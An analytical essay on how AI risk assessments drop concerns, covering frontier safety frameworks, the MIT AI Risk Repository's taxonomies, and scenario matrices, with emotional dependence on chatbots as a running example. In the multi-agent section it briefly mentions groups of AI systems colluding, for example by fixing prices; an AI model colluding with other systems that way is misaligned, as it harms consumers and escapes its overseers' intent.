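# What structured AI risk assessments systematically leave out

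## What a structured risk assessment is and how a concern can drop out of it

A structured risk assessment considers risks through categories, axes or thresholds fixed in advance. Companies, governments and researchers now assess artificial intelligence (AI) largely in this way, as engineers have long assessed aircraft and power stations. Before anyone examines a particular AI system, someone has decided which kinds of harm to look for, and often how large a harm must be to count. These decisions make the work manageable, but they also mean that a serious concern can go unexamined because the assessment has no place for it.

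### Basic terms

A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage or a dangerous virus. In safety work, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so the same live wire is a small risk in a locked cabinet and a large one in a playground. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes both definitions from international safety standards. It also gives a wider definition of risk from the general management standard ISO 31000, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under this definition, a company that considers only its own objectives may overlook harm to strangers that doesn't affect those objectives.

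A risk taxonomy is a set of defined categories that assessors use to sort risks. Some taxonomies are very broad, such as the one in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public collection of AI risks.

A scenario matrix is a grid of possible futures made by combining a few uncertain factors, usually two. Two factors with two extremes each produce four cells. Planners briefly describe the world in each cell and then ask how a policy would fare in all four.

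A capability threshold is a described level of model ability that triggers predetermined safeguards. Older industries tend to set limits on the harm itself. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this uses ability as a stand-in for risk and leaves the likelihood and severity of harm unstated.

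For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds describes a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra had met this threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level, where it requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

Thresholds of this kind usually appear in a frontier safety framework, which is an AI company's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it measures them and what it does at each threshold. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies.

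### Why assessors fix the structure in advance

Two people who assess the same chatbot without shared categories will list different worries, and it will be hard to tell whether they disagree about the chatbot or just thought of different things. Shared categories remove much of that difficulty. Stelling and colleagues also used a fixed structure, scoring each framework against 65 criteria, each with its own checklist, and two further researchers reviewed the scores. Even so, Stelling's team accepts that reasonable evaluators could differ over whether a company has addressed a point "partially" or "moderately".

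They also keep their method constant so that later versions of a framework can be compared with earlier ones. If the categories changed every year, nobody could tell whether a company's score improved because the company had become safer or because the assessment had changed.

Another reason is accountability. Once a company has published a limit before testing a model, loosening it is awkward because outsiders can see the change. But Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker between versions, and where a company gave no reasons, readers could not easily tell legitimate adaptation from backsliding.

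A concern can also drop out because a safety team has limited testers and time before a release. OpenAI says in its main frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That seems right as far as it goes, since a team that pursued every concern equally would probably test none of them well.

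A structured risk assessment is meant to leave some things out, so an omission is not by itself a mistake. But a completed form looks as if it covers everything. Koessler and Schuett, whose work Ziosi and colleagues discuss, recommend taxonomies because they reduce blind spots, but warn that they can also give a misleading sense of completeness.

### Five points at which a concern can drop out

Ziosi and colleagues divide risk management into the usual stages of planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A concern can drop out at any of the first four, and in two different ways during identification.

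The scope of an assessment, or its definition of risk, may exclude a concern during planning, often before anyone has mentioned it. Suppose a developer assesses a chatbot only for its intended use as an office assistant. If customers ask it about their medicines, the assessment does not cover any resulting harm, however common the practice becomes. Safety standards therefore ask developers to also consider foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

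A concern can also drop out because it fits none of the assessment's categories. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied monitor between two and four areas of risk, typically drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. If many banks used the same model to judge loan applications, it could make the same error at all of them in the same week. That error fits none of these areas, so the assessment has no place for it unless the assessors keep a residual "other" category for risks the named ones do not cover.

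An assessor who wants to keep the problem may instead force it into a category that hides its main feature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, has a heading for reliability, which covers failures such as invented facts and misleading advice. The lending error would fit there, but a reader who saw it there would ask how often the model is wrong, whereas the danger comes from every bank being wrong at once. A model with a lower error rate could still cause the crisis. This loss is harder to notice than an omission because the concern appears in the list and the assessor can mark it as covered.

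A concern can have a suitable category and still drop out of an assessment because nothing measures it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no capability levels for it. It argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be correct, but without such levels the category has no threshold that a model could cross. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that criteria based on capability are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights.

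Finally, a concern may fall below a severity cut-off. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people and injured nobody else would count as severe under the second document but not the first. The cut-offs serve different purposes and neither is absurd, but someone had to choose them.

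The order of these points varies. OpenAI, for example, uses its severity cut-off near the start, as one of several tests for deciding what to track. More importantly, a repair at one point may only move the loss to the next. A concern that gets its own category may still be dropped because nobody can measure it, or because the harm is measurable but stays under the cut-off. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to the combined effect, saying that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

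### Risks nobody thought of and risks somebody dropped

Some risks are missing from an assessment because nobody had thought of them at the time. Others are excluded items, which are concerns that someone raised, or could have raised from what people already knew, but that the assessment did not carry forward. The two kinds of omission need different remedies, but readers cannot tell them apart from the finished document alone.

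Assessors can search for unconceived risks by studying incident reports, asking people from other fields, or using open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a list of expected failures. Better documentation won't help with these risks because there is nothing yet to document. An excluded concern is already known, so someone needs to record that it came up, why the assessors set it aside and what would make them look at it again.

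Stelling and colleagues score these two practices separately, and the companies do badly on both. All twelve scored between 0 and 10% on processes for finding unknown risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining why they exclude an area of risk. The scores cover published commitments, so a company may do more in private, though outsiders have no way to check.

In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI announced a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". At least one company has also given a usable reason for an exclusion. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and the risk of self-replicating AI because it considers the studies of their likelihood too immature. Stating this reason is useful because critics who disagree know to bring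 better studies, whereas they would have no argument to answer if Cohere had given none.

The boundary is not sharp, because a concern can be familiar to psychiatrists but unknown to the engineers who write the assessment. It makes sense to treat such a concern as an excluded item, since the knowledge existed and the engineers didn't ask for it.

### One concern in three structures: emotional dependence on a chatbot

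Some people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying pattern as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment, but warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. Dependence may be more common on companion services, which developers design for lasting personal relationships. Some of these services report tens of millions of users. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists emotional dependence among their suggested risks and calls the whole area underexplored.

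A broad taxonomy can include emotional dependence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, explicitly includes it in the definition of a category called "Overreliance and unsafe use". But the category also covers people who trust wrong answers, and several of the company statements collected under it are about that. Palantir gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output, and Salesforce warns of users who do not examine outputs critically. SAP's policy does address attachment, asking developers not to encourage users' affection and to make clear that the social interaction is simulated. A company could do everything Palantir and Salesforce recommend without helping a lonely user, so counting the companies that address the category would not show how many address emotional dependence.

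Other taxonomies would put the concern elsewhere. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest heading is probably "risks to human autonomy", which the report groups with labour market changes as a society-wide effect. Either way, the taxonomy includes the concern, but inclusion does not show how much it matters.

Whether a concern shows up in a scenario matrix depends on the axes planners choose and hardly at all on how many people it affects. Suppose they cross the speed of AI progress (slow or fast) with control over the best models (a few companies or almost anyone). People could become dependent on chatbots in all four futures, since existing chatbots are already good enough for that. Because dependence doesn't distinguish one future from another, the planners have no particular reason to write about it. They can add it as something common to all four, but the grid doesn't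 prompt them to. If they had chosen how much people turn to AI for company as an axis, dependence would have dominated half the grid.

The concern does not meet the thresholds in a severity-based list. The *Preparedness Framework* covers only risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or of enormous economic damage, and OpenAI studies emotional well-being outside that framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower cut-off, but its figures refer to a single incident, and dependence harms people one at a time over months. The concern also does not fit well in its category of harmful manipulation, which OpenAI defines as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples, because a user can grow attached to a chatbot without anyone planning it.

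A lower cut-off would not fully solve this, because capability thresholds are based on the assumption that danger grows with ability. OpenAI's own results suggest that the risk of emotional dependence does not simply follow ability. In automated tests on difficult conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 50% of the time, and the October version, seven weeks later, did so 97% of the time. The improvement came from training aimed at this behaviour, which a threshold for general ability would not have measured.

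Emotional dependence is therefore a known risk that was excluded, though OpenAI did not ignore it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a dedicated test that the company introduced with the October version. The company also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. The dedicated test checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's policies, but no part of it tracks whether users become dependent. Even judging single replies is uncertain, because clinicians who rated responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

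The exclusion mainly affects what happens after a bad result. OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches a "High" threshold on the list until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. When OpenAI announced the new tests for emotional reliance, it named no result that would block a model's release. The list also influences later revisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's existing critical thresholds. The changes it announced alongside the rewrite concerned monitoring, security and alignment, but not emotional dependence.

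## Risk taxonomies and the risks that could not be sorted

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a taxonomy built from other taxonomies. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, copied out 1,725 entries and sorted them into a common set of categories. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes each step, so readers can trace concerns from the original documents to their categories and see where some dropped out.

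| Step | Items considered | Items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Screening titles and abstracts | 17,288 records | 91 |
| Reading full texts | 91 documents | 43 |
| Considering later recommendations, to December 2025 | 122 documents | 31 |
| Sorting by cause | 1,725 risks | 1,480 |
| Sorting by type of harm | 1,725 risks | 1,506 |

### Finding the documents

In April 2024 the team searched academic databases for English-language work that combined a term for AI with words such as "taxonomy" and "risk". Two researchers then screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions and shows them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped under preset rules, one of which was a run of 50 irrelevant records, and did not screen the remaining 9,343.

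The rules are meant to catch 95% of the relevant records, so the researchers accepted some loss from the start. They also nearly missed one of the four key papers they had said the program ought to find. Its first model ranked that paper several thousand places down the queue, which they blamed on a bug, but a different model placed it within the first two records. An equally relevant paper that wasn't on their list could have been missed without anyone noticing.

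Of the first 43 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts. A team that relied on keywords alone would have missed about half of them.

The scope rules also excluded documents about a single sector, such as medicine, or a single category of risk, because the team wanted broad classifications. The team added the single-category rule after registering its plan, and it lists the rejected documents in a public spreadsheet. These rules make sense for a general taxonomy, but a new kind of risk may well get its first careful treatment in a document about nothing else. Fortunately, the team seems to have applied the single-category rule loosely. One of the 74 documents is entirely about harm to animals, and another is about AI systems that interact with one another.

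### Stretching an existing taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues copied each risk in its original wording, then sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers sort as many items as they can into an existing taxonomy. They look for themes among the items that don't fit, change the categories to make room, and repeat until the categories hold everything relevant. The team did this twice because some of the documents classify risks by cause and others by type of harm.

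The team based its categories of harm on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, which had six areas. One author tried to sort 100 risks into it. The risks that did not fit were most often technical failures and security weaknesses in AI systems themselves, so the team added a seventh area and several smaller categories. The same author then sorted another 100 risks, followed by the remaining 577, and the team revised the taxonomy after each round. The resulting Domain Taxonomy now has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

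Risks that did not fit the original six areas led the team to add a domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That domain is now the largest in the Repository, with 26% of all the risks.

To classify causes, the team adapted Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous. The final Causal Taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these three criteria also has an "Other" option.

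### The entries that coders left out

The team could not code 245 of the 1,725 risks by cause. Of these, 136 were described in too little detail, and 87 did not fit the team's definition of risk, which requires the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. One earlier review, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. Slattery and colleagues do not break down the other 22, but they say some descriptions were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". They give similar reasons, but no separate counts, for the 219 risks they could not code by domain.

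Most of this is probably a minor loss, since nobody can assess a bare heading. But damage to political and economic institutions would be an enormous harm, and it dropped out because its description was vague. The coders were right not to guess what was meant, but excluding vague entries favours risks that people already understand well enough to describe precisely, and early warnings are often vague. The team already writes to authors to ask for missing frameworks, so it could ask them about unclear entries too.

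### What "Other" contains

Emotional dependence on a chatbot shows why a cause can be hard to assign. The user keeps coming back, the company designed the product, and the model produces the affectionate replies. In the Repository's subdomain for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence, coders attributed 45% of the risks to humans, 23% to AI systems and 32% to "Other".

"Other" is the causing entity for 21% of coded risks across the whole database, or 20% in the paper's supplement. Slattery and colleagues use this residual category both for risks that arise from the interaction between humans and AI and for risks whose source leaves the cause ambiguous or unspecified. They don't say how many there are of each. Their supplement illustrates "Other" with a sentence warning that the complex software toolchain behind language models "could bring threats". The sentence doesn't specify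 whether people or AI systems would exploit the toolchain, and it has little to do with interaction between them. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the website of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, defines the category as some other reason or an ambiguous one, and does not mention interaction.

"Other" accounts for 50% of the risks in the subdomain of loss of human agency and 41% in pollution of the information ecosystem, but only 7% in toxic content and 3% in dangerous capabilities. Loss of agency involves both people, who hand over decisions, and an AI system, which makes them. We would expect this pattern if much of "Other" were about interaction between people and AI systems, though authors may also write more vaguely about social problems than technical ones.

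The coders' first version of the taxonomy included "both" and "unclear" among the possible causes. After one round of coding, they worried that a single "ambiguous" category would mix unclear descriptions with risks that came from something else (one document mentioned aliens), so they proposed separate categories for "other" and "ambiguous". In the next round they simplified every question to three answers, which merged the two categories into "Other". As a result, about 8% of the risks are coded "Other" on all three questions. These risks count as coded, but the codes don't show who causes them, whether anyone intends them or when they happen.

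Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI systems through technical standards. They propose no matching measure for "Other", so a regulator who followed the suggestion would have no specific way to address about a fifth of the database, including risks that need changes to both the product and the way people use it.

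### Why few incidents have "Other" as their cause

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, uses the same three causal questions. Of 988 classified incidents, it attributes 699 to AI systems, 281 to humans and only 8, or 0.8%, to "Other". These figures do not show that harm from human-AI interaction is common in theory but rare in practice.

The Repository's figure reflects how authors write about possible harms, often in a single general sentence. An incident report describes a particular event with a named product and usually a known victim, so there is nearly always someone or something to name as the cause. The coding also differed. The Repository's coders were told not to read anything into the text, whereas software labelled the incidents, using a definition of "Other" that doesn't mention interaction. A program that picks the more prominent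 of two causes would produce very few "Other" labels even if most incidents involved both.

The incidents are also a selective sample. Five of the seven domains account for 948 of them, which leaves at most 40, or 4%, for the other two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Those two domains hold about 26% of the risks in the Repository. People can report a car crash or a fake video on the day it happens, but a gradual loss of skills or decline in job quality doesn't happen on a particular day. Incident databases can help people find new risks, but mainly those that show up as events.

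### Sorting without an "Other" category

The Domain Taxonomy has no residual category. Coders put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain or leave it uncoded, so a risk that fits badly may end up in a subdomain that hides its main feature.

The document about harm to animals is an example. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) says the document covers intentional harms to animals, some socially accepted and some condemned, as well as unintentional harms and missed benefits. The coverage table marks only one subdomain for it, environmental harm, whose definition mentions the energy use of data centres and the carbon footprint of hardware. Someone concerned about an AI system that makes it easier to mistreat farm animals would be unlikely to look there, and a company could run its data centres entirely on solar power without reducing that mistreatment.

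Lethal autonomous weapons had their own category in an early draft, but the final version groups them with cyberattacks and mass harm under "Malicious actors & misuse". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that such weapons can also malfunction and cause unintended harm, but they treat the risk as mostly one of deliberate human decisions. That may be true of most entries. Even so, an engineer who wants to know how autonomous weapons fail would need to search a domain about people who use AI to do harm.

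Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star discuss this trade-off in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems such as the International Classification of Diseases. They write that an ideal system follows consistent principles, has categories that don't overlap and covers everything, but they found no working system that did all of this. Residual categories such as "other" hold the cases that don't fit elsewhere. Bowker and Star see an advantage in them, since a doctor who chooses "other" for a cause of death signals uncertainty, while a forced choice would look like solid data. But a doctor in a hurry may use "other" too often.

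By this reasoning, the 21% in the Causal Taxonomy is better than a neat division between humans and AI that the sources don't support. The Domain Taxonomy would probably benefit from an "Other" subdomain too. Harm to animals would at least be recorded there as a risk that didn't fit, and whoever next revised the categories could find it.

### What pooling shows about each taxonomy

Coverage is the share of relevant risks that an assessment's categories include. Nobody has a complete list of relevant risks, so Slattery and colleagues measure other classifications against their own 24 subdomains. The average classification covers 8 of them, the broadest covers 20, and some cover only one.

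Measured coverage depends a good deal on how finely one divides the subject. The average document covers 67% of the seven domains but only a third of the subdomains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's generative AI profile, a guide that companies use to manage risk, has entries in all seven domains but covers only 10 of the 24 subdomains. In the domain for AI system safety, the only subdomain it covers is lack of transparency. The method may slightly understate coverage, since an entry that deals with two problems counts toward only one subdomain.

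Only 3% of the documents include AI welfare (how people should treat AI systems that might be able to suffer), and only 7% include risks from interactions between AI systems. The gap may extend beyond academic classifications to laws and other governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the Repository, used a language model to rate such documents from a large public collection against the same taxonomy, and these two subdomains were among the least covered there too.

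The best argument for taxonomies is that they reveal gaps in individual frameworks. A company that used a typical framework as its checklist would have no entries for 16 of the 24 subdomains, and it couldn't discover this from the framework alone. Comparing many frameworks makes the gap visible. Neil Thompson, one of the Repository's creators, described this as a purpose of the project in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, saying that people should notice if everyone concentrates on one type of risk and overlooks others of similar importance. Comparison also exposes differences in vocabulary. "Privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't watch its citizens, so two assessors who both ticked "privacy" may have checked different things.

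However, the database contains only risks that at least one of its 74 sources named, and those sources are not fully independent. Six come from DeepMind, including three by Weidinger and colleagues, whose taxonomy also supplied the original categories. Twenty are narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature, so they partly repeat earlier work. All 74 are in English. The team told ITPro that the database might still lack emerging and sector-specific risks and reflect the researchers' own biases.

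A low percentage also doesn't show that a risk deserves more attention. Slattery and colleagues did not assess how likely or severe the risks are, which they say the right balance would depend on. AI welfare is probably rare in these documents because many of their authors never considered it, though they may have considered it and thought it unimportant. If they never considered it, their categories won't prompt anyone who borrows them to consider it either.

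### How multi-agent risks got a category

Multi-agent risks arise when autonomous AI systems interact with one another. The first edition of the Repository, in August 2024, had 23 subdomains, none of them for these risks. The second edition, in December, added 13 documents and about 300 risks but kept the same subdomains. From then on, a single author extracted and coded the new material, flagging unclear cases for discussion. The MIT AI Risk Initiative described adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025.

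The change came in the third edition, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) dates to April 2025. According to *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, this edition added a subdomain for multi-agent risks to reflect recent research. Three of its nine new documents discuss these risks, and one, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about them. That paper describes three main ways groups of AI systems fail, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*. They may fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal, come into conflict because their goals differ, or cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by fixing prices.

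The coverage table shows no multi-agent risks in the 56 documents from the first two editions. Perhaps none of them mentioned the subject, or perhaps a few did, but coders put those entries in whichever subdomain seemed closest and nobody went back to them. The team's notes on how the categories developed don't cover this addition, so readers can't tell which happened. If older multi-agent entries are still in other subdomains, the 7% figure is too low.

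The new subdomain now holds about 3% of the coded risks, roughly 45 entries, from five documents. The subject therefore went from no category to a well-filled one largely because a specialised report appeared and the team accepted it. A company that used the Repository as a checklist in early 2025 would have found no heading for it. The AI Incident Database still has none, because in 2026 it still lists the original 23 subdomains.

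### Risks that arise between categories

The multi-agent subdomain covers interactions between AI systems but not interactions between risks, which are a more general problem for any taxonomy that assigns each item to a single category.

Part of the problem is that categories overlap. Disinformation written by AI belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, but the Repository's coders had to choose one. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026), a guide to a tool for exploring the Repository and related datasets, reports the same limitation for incidents, which each have a single domain although they often span several. Overlap is fairly easy to fix, because coders could record a second category.

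A second label would not capture a harm that appears only when two risks occur together. In the earlier example of many banks sharing one lending model, the Repository would classify the model's errors as a lack of robustness and its supplier's hold on the market as centralisation of power. An auditor might find the error rate acceptable and a competition authority might find the supplier's market share acceptable. Both could be right, but neither would have a reason to examine the two risks together.

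The 24 subdomains can be combined into 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. If an assessor spent one hour on each, the pairs would take about seven weeks and the groups of three about a year. Most of these combinations are probably of no interest, so a team shouldn't need to review them all, but a list of 24 separate items doesn't help it choose the few that matter.

AI agents that each work properly can still cause harm when they interact, as the Gradient Institute notes in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*. Slattery and colleagues describe an experiment, taken from the report by Hammond and colleagues, in which driving models had learned either American or Indian conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. All the models had the goal of clearing a path, but when the two types shared a road, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios. Testing each type only with others of its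 kind could easily have missed this.

Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture interactions between risks. They also expect new categories to emerge where their existing domains meet, for instance when developers combine language models with robots. If they are right, the next important omission may be a risk that combines two domains the taxonomy already includes.

### Would other people sort the risks in the same way?

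Before screening the documents, two researchers independently judged the same 23 records and agreed on 21. They later both checked 10% of the full texts and agreed on all of them. These checks concern the choice of documents. To sort the risks, one person coded each one and discussed it with colleagues where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people extract and code everything would have reduced the chance of error or bias. They have not tested whether independent users would put new risks in the same categories, and they recommend such a test with coders from outside the team.

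The missing test matters most for the smallest figures. The AI safety domain appears in 78% of the documents, and a few disputed decisions would hardly change that figure. AI welfare appears in two documents, so a single different decision could change the count to one or three.

It also matters for the Repository's main purpose, giving people a shared way to talk about risk. Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist and document how they address each relevant one. Suppose two companies find that their chatbots give lonely users bad advice. One might record this as false information and the other as overreliance. A regulator who counted the entries would then see two different problems, although the companies had only classified the same problem differently.

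## Scenario matrices and the uncertainties left off the axes

Unlike a taxonomy, which should have a place for every relevant risk, a scenario matrix is built around two uncertainties. Planners choose these as axes from a long list of factors that might shape the future. They may fix each remaining factor at one value, work it into the scenario stories or leave it out, and readers of the finished grid often can't tell which.

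### From a list of driving forces to four stories

Planners begin by listing driving forces, such as the price of computing, public opinion or the speed of AI progress. They rank each force by its importance to their question and by its uncertainty. They treat important but predictable forces, such as an ageing population, as background to every scenario, and drop those that are uncertain but unimportant. They then select the two forces that rank highest on both measures, as Futuribles' *Scenario Building* explains. Combining two extremes of each force gives four possible worlds, and the planners write a story about each.

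Pierre Wack created this approach at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of scenario techniques, calls it a very good method but notes that consultants have made it the default for all their scenario work.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is a recent AI example. Its axes are the pace of AI progress (exponential or incremental) and workers' AI skills (widespread or limited). Exponential progress with limited skills gives "The Age of Displacement", for instance, while incremental progress with widespread skills gives the "Co-Pilot Economy".

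Regulation is not an axis, but it still appears in the stories. In one of the two fast-progress stories, regulation lags behind the technology. In the other, some governments try to restrict mass deployment, but competition makes the restrictions untenable. The writers chose to have regulation fail in both stories, but a reader could easily conclude that fast progress makes it fail. The matrix has no cell for fast progress under effective regulation, the future that many regulators would most want to examine.

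### Counting the combinations

Suppose planners identify ten yes-or-no uncertainties, which gives 1,024 possible combinations of answers. A matrix uses two of the uncertainties as axes, a pair that can be chosen in 45 ways, and leaves the other eight open, so each of its four cells covers 256 combinations. A detailed story written for a cell usually settles the other eight answers too. Four such stories therefore describe only 4 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 0.4%.

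Most of the missing combinations probably differ only in details that don't matter to the decision, but an uncertainty left off the axes can determine whether a policy works. Suppose a policy fails whenever uncertainties C and D are both "yes", which is true of 256 combinations. If the planners chose A and B as their axes, the policy fails in a quarter of the combinations in every cell. They can't see this from the grid, and they will see it in a story only if its writer happens to set both C and D to "yes". Of the 45 possible pairs of axes, 28 include neither C nor D, 16 include one of them, and only the pair C and D puts all the failures in one cell.

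Ranking the uncertainties should help planners choose better axes than they would at random. But they rank them before testing the policy, so they don't yet know what would make it fail.

A few more stories would help a great deal if the planners chose them well. Six are enough to cover every combination of answers to any two of the ten questions. In one story, all ten answers are "no". Each uncertainty is "yes" in a different set of three of the other five stories, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap, but neither contains the other, so every pair of uncertainties appears in all four combinations. Some of the six stories might be implausible, and they could still miss a failure that needed three conditions at once. Even so, at least one would include the failure caused by C and D, whichever two uncertainties those were.

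### Keeping more factors and deleting combinations

General morphological analysis keeps more than two factors and allows each of them several values, so the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) gives the example of a problem with seven factors of six values each, which has 279,936 combinations. Analysts therefore check whether each pair of values could exist together and delete every combination that contains a pair they judge impossible. According to Ritchey, this typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations.

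A smaller example shows how much depends on each judgement. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. Suppose the analysts decide that "AI progress stalls" is incompatible with "AI causes mass unemployment". The other three factors can each take any of four values, so this one decision removes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, combinations. The method is practical because the analysts have only 160 pairs of values to consider. Rejecting about a fifth of those pairs at random would remove roughly 90% of the combinations.

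The decision in this example is also doubtful, because companies could go on replacing workers with the AI they already had. If the analysts were wrong, they would have ruled out 64 futures without looking at each one. Morphological analysis marks such futures as impossible, whereas a two-axis matrix only leaves them undescribed.

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for rejecting a pair of values. The two values may contradict each other logically, they may be very unlikely together in practice, or the analysts may exclude the pair on normative grounds. He says analysts should use normative exclusions with care, label them clearly, and keep an open mind about combinations that seem impossible or "just plain weird", since some turn out to be new ideas.

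### What became of 25 uncertainties about AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published an unusually full account of how it built a set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 uncertainties that could change major policy or investment decisions, and kept nine that seemed as causally independent of one another as possible, including automated AI research, guardrails against misuse and a multilateral safety agreement. It set the others aside as either "upstream", because they mattered mainly as causes of the nine, or "downstream", because they mainly followed from them.

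*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five finished scenarios, each with two endings, and many of the rejected uncertainties reappear in them.

| Uncertainty | Reason for setting it aside | Where it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of training data | Upstream of automated AI research | A fixed assumption in "The Plateau" |
| Public backlash against AI | Upstream of a safety agreement | An assumption in "Diplomacy", where it pushes governments to act |
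| A company passes its own safety limit without adequate safeguards | Upstream of a safety agreement | An event in "Diplomacy", set in February 2029 |
| Chinese action against Taiwan | Upstream of the US-China arms race | An event in the ending "Hot War" |
| Job losses | Downstream of automated AI research | A consequence in "Big AI" |

These concerns therefore remain in the document, but they no longer vary independently. In "The Plateau", developers run short of data, AI agents remain unreliable and investors lose interest, all in the same few years. A reader can't tell which of these stops progress, or what governments should do if only one of them happens. The Centre defined the rejected uncertainties in measurable terms, such as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress. Meeting one of those definitions could also serve as a signpost that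 an assumption needs reviewing.

The causal reasoning was sometimes narrow. The team rejected one uncertainty, whether at least half of Americans would come to see AI systems as conscious, because it seemed mostly to affect the chances and details of a safety agreement. But such a belief would presumably also affect how attached people became to chatbots and whether they would let a company switch one off. Neither effect appears among the core nine, so the team had no way to see that this uncertainty mattered.

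Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The Centre describes four rules that together reduce these to 210. The team then discussed the remaining combinations and grouped them into about ten narratives. If changing a factor would not alter a narrative's lesson, the team treated the variation as minor. Most of the narrowing probably happened at this stage, which is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

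The rules removed some important futures. One rule applies to futures without a safety agreement. It discards any in which a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The Centre assumes that these can't both be true, which is right if the leading developer is American. But a Chinese developer with a year's lead would meet both definitions as written, so the rule removes that future.

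Another rule excludes futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. The Centre left these futures out "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. This is close to what Ritchey calls a normative exclusion, and the Centre deserves credit for stating it. (Its notation for the rule mistakenly excludes the reverse, open models with inadequate guardrails, which is the case it meant to keep.) The exclusion could greatly affect policy judgements. Someone who used the remaining combinations to assess a ban on powerful open models would see the harm the ban might prevent but not the benefits it might destroy. One ending, "A Bright Winter", describes useful and mostly harmless open models, but they are older or smaller ones.

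Reviewers identified at least one scenario the team had missed. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. After some of its 20 outside experts suggested that rivals might instead settle into a long, wary standoff, the team added that as a separate ending.

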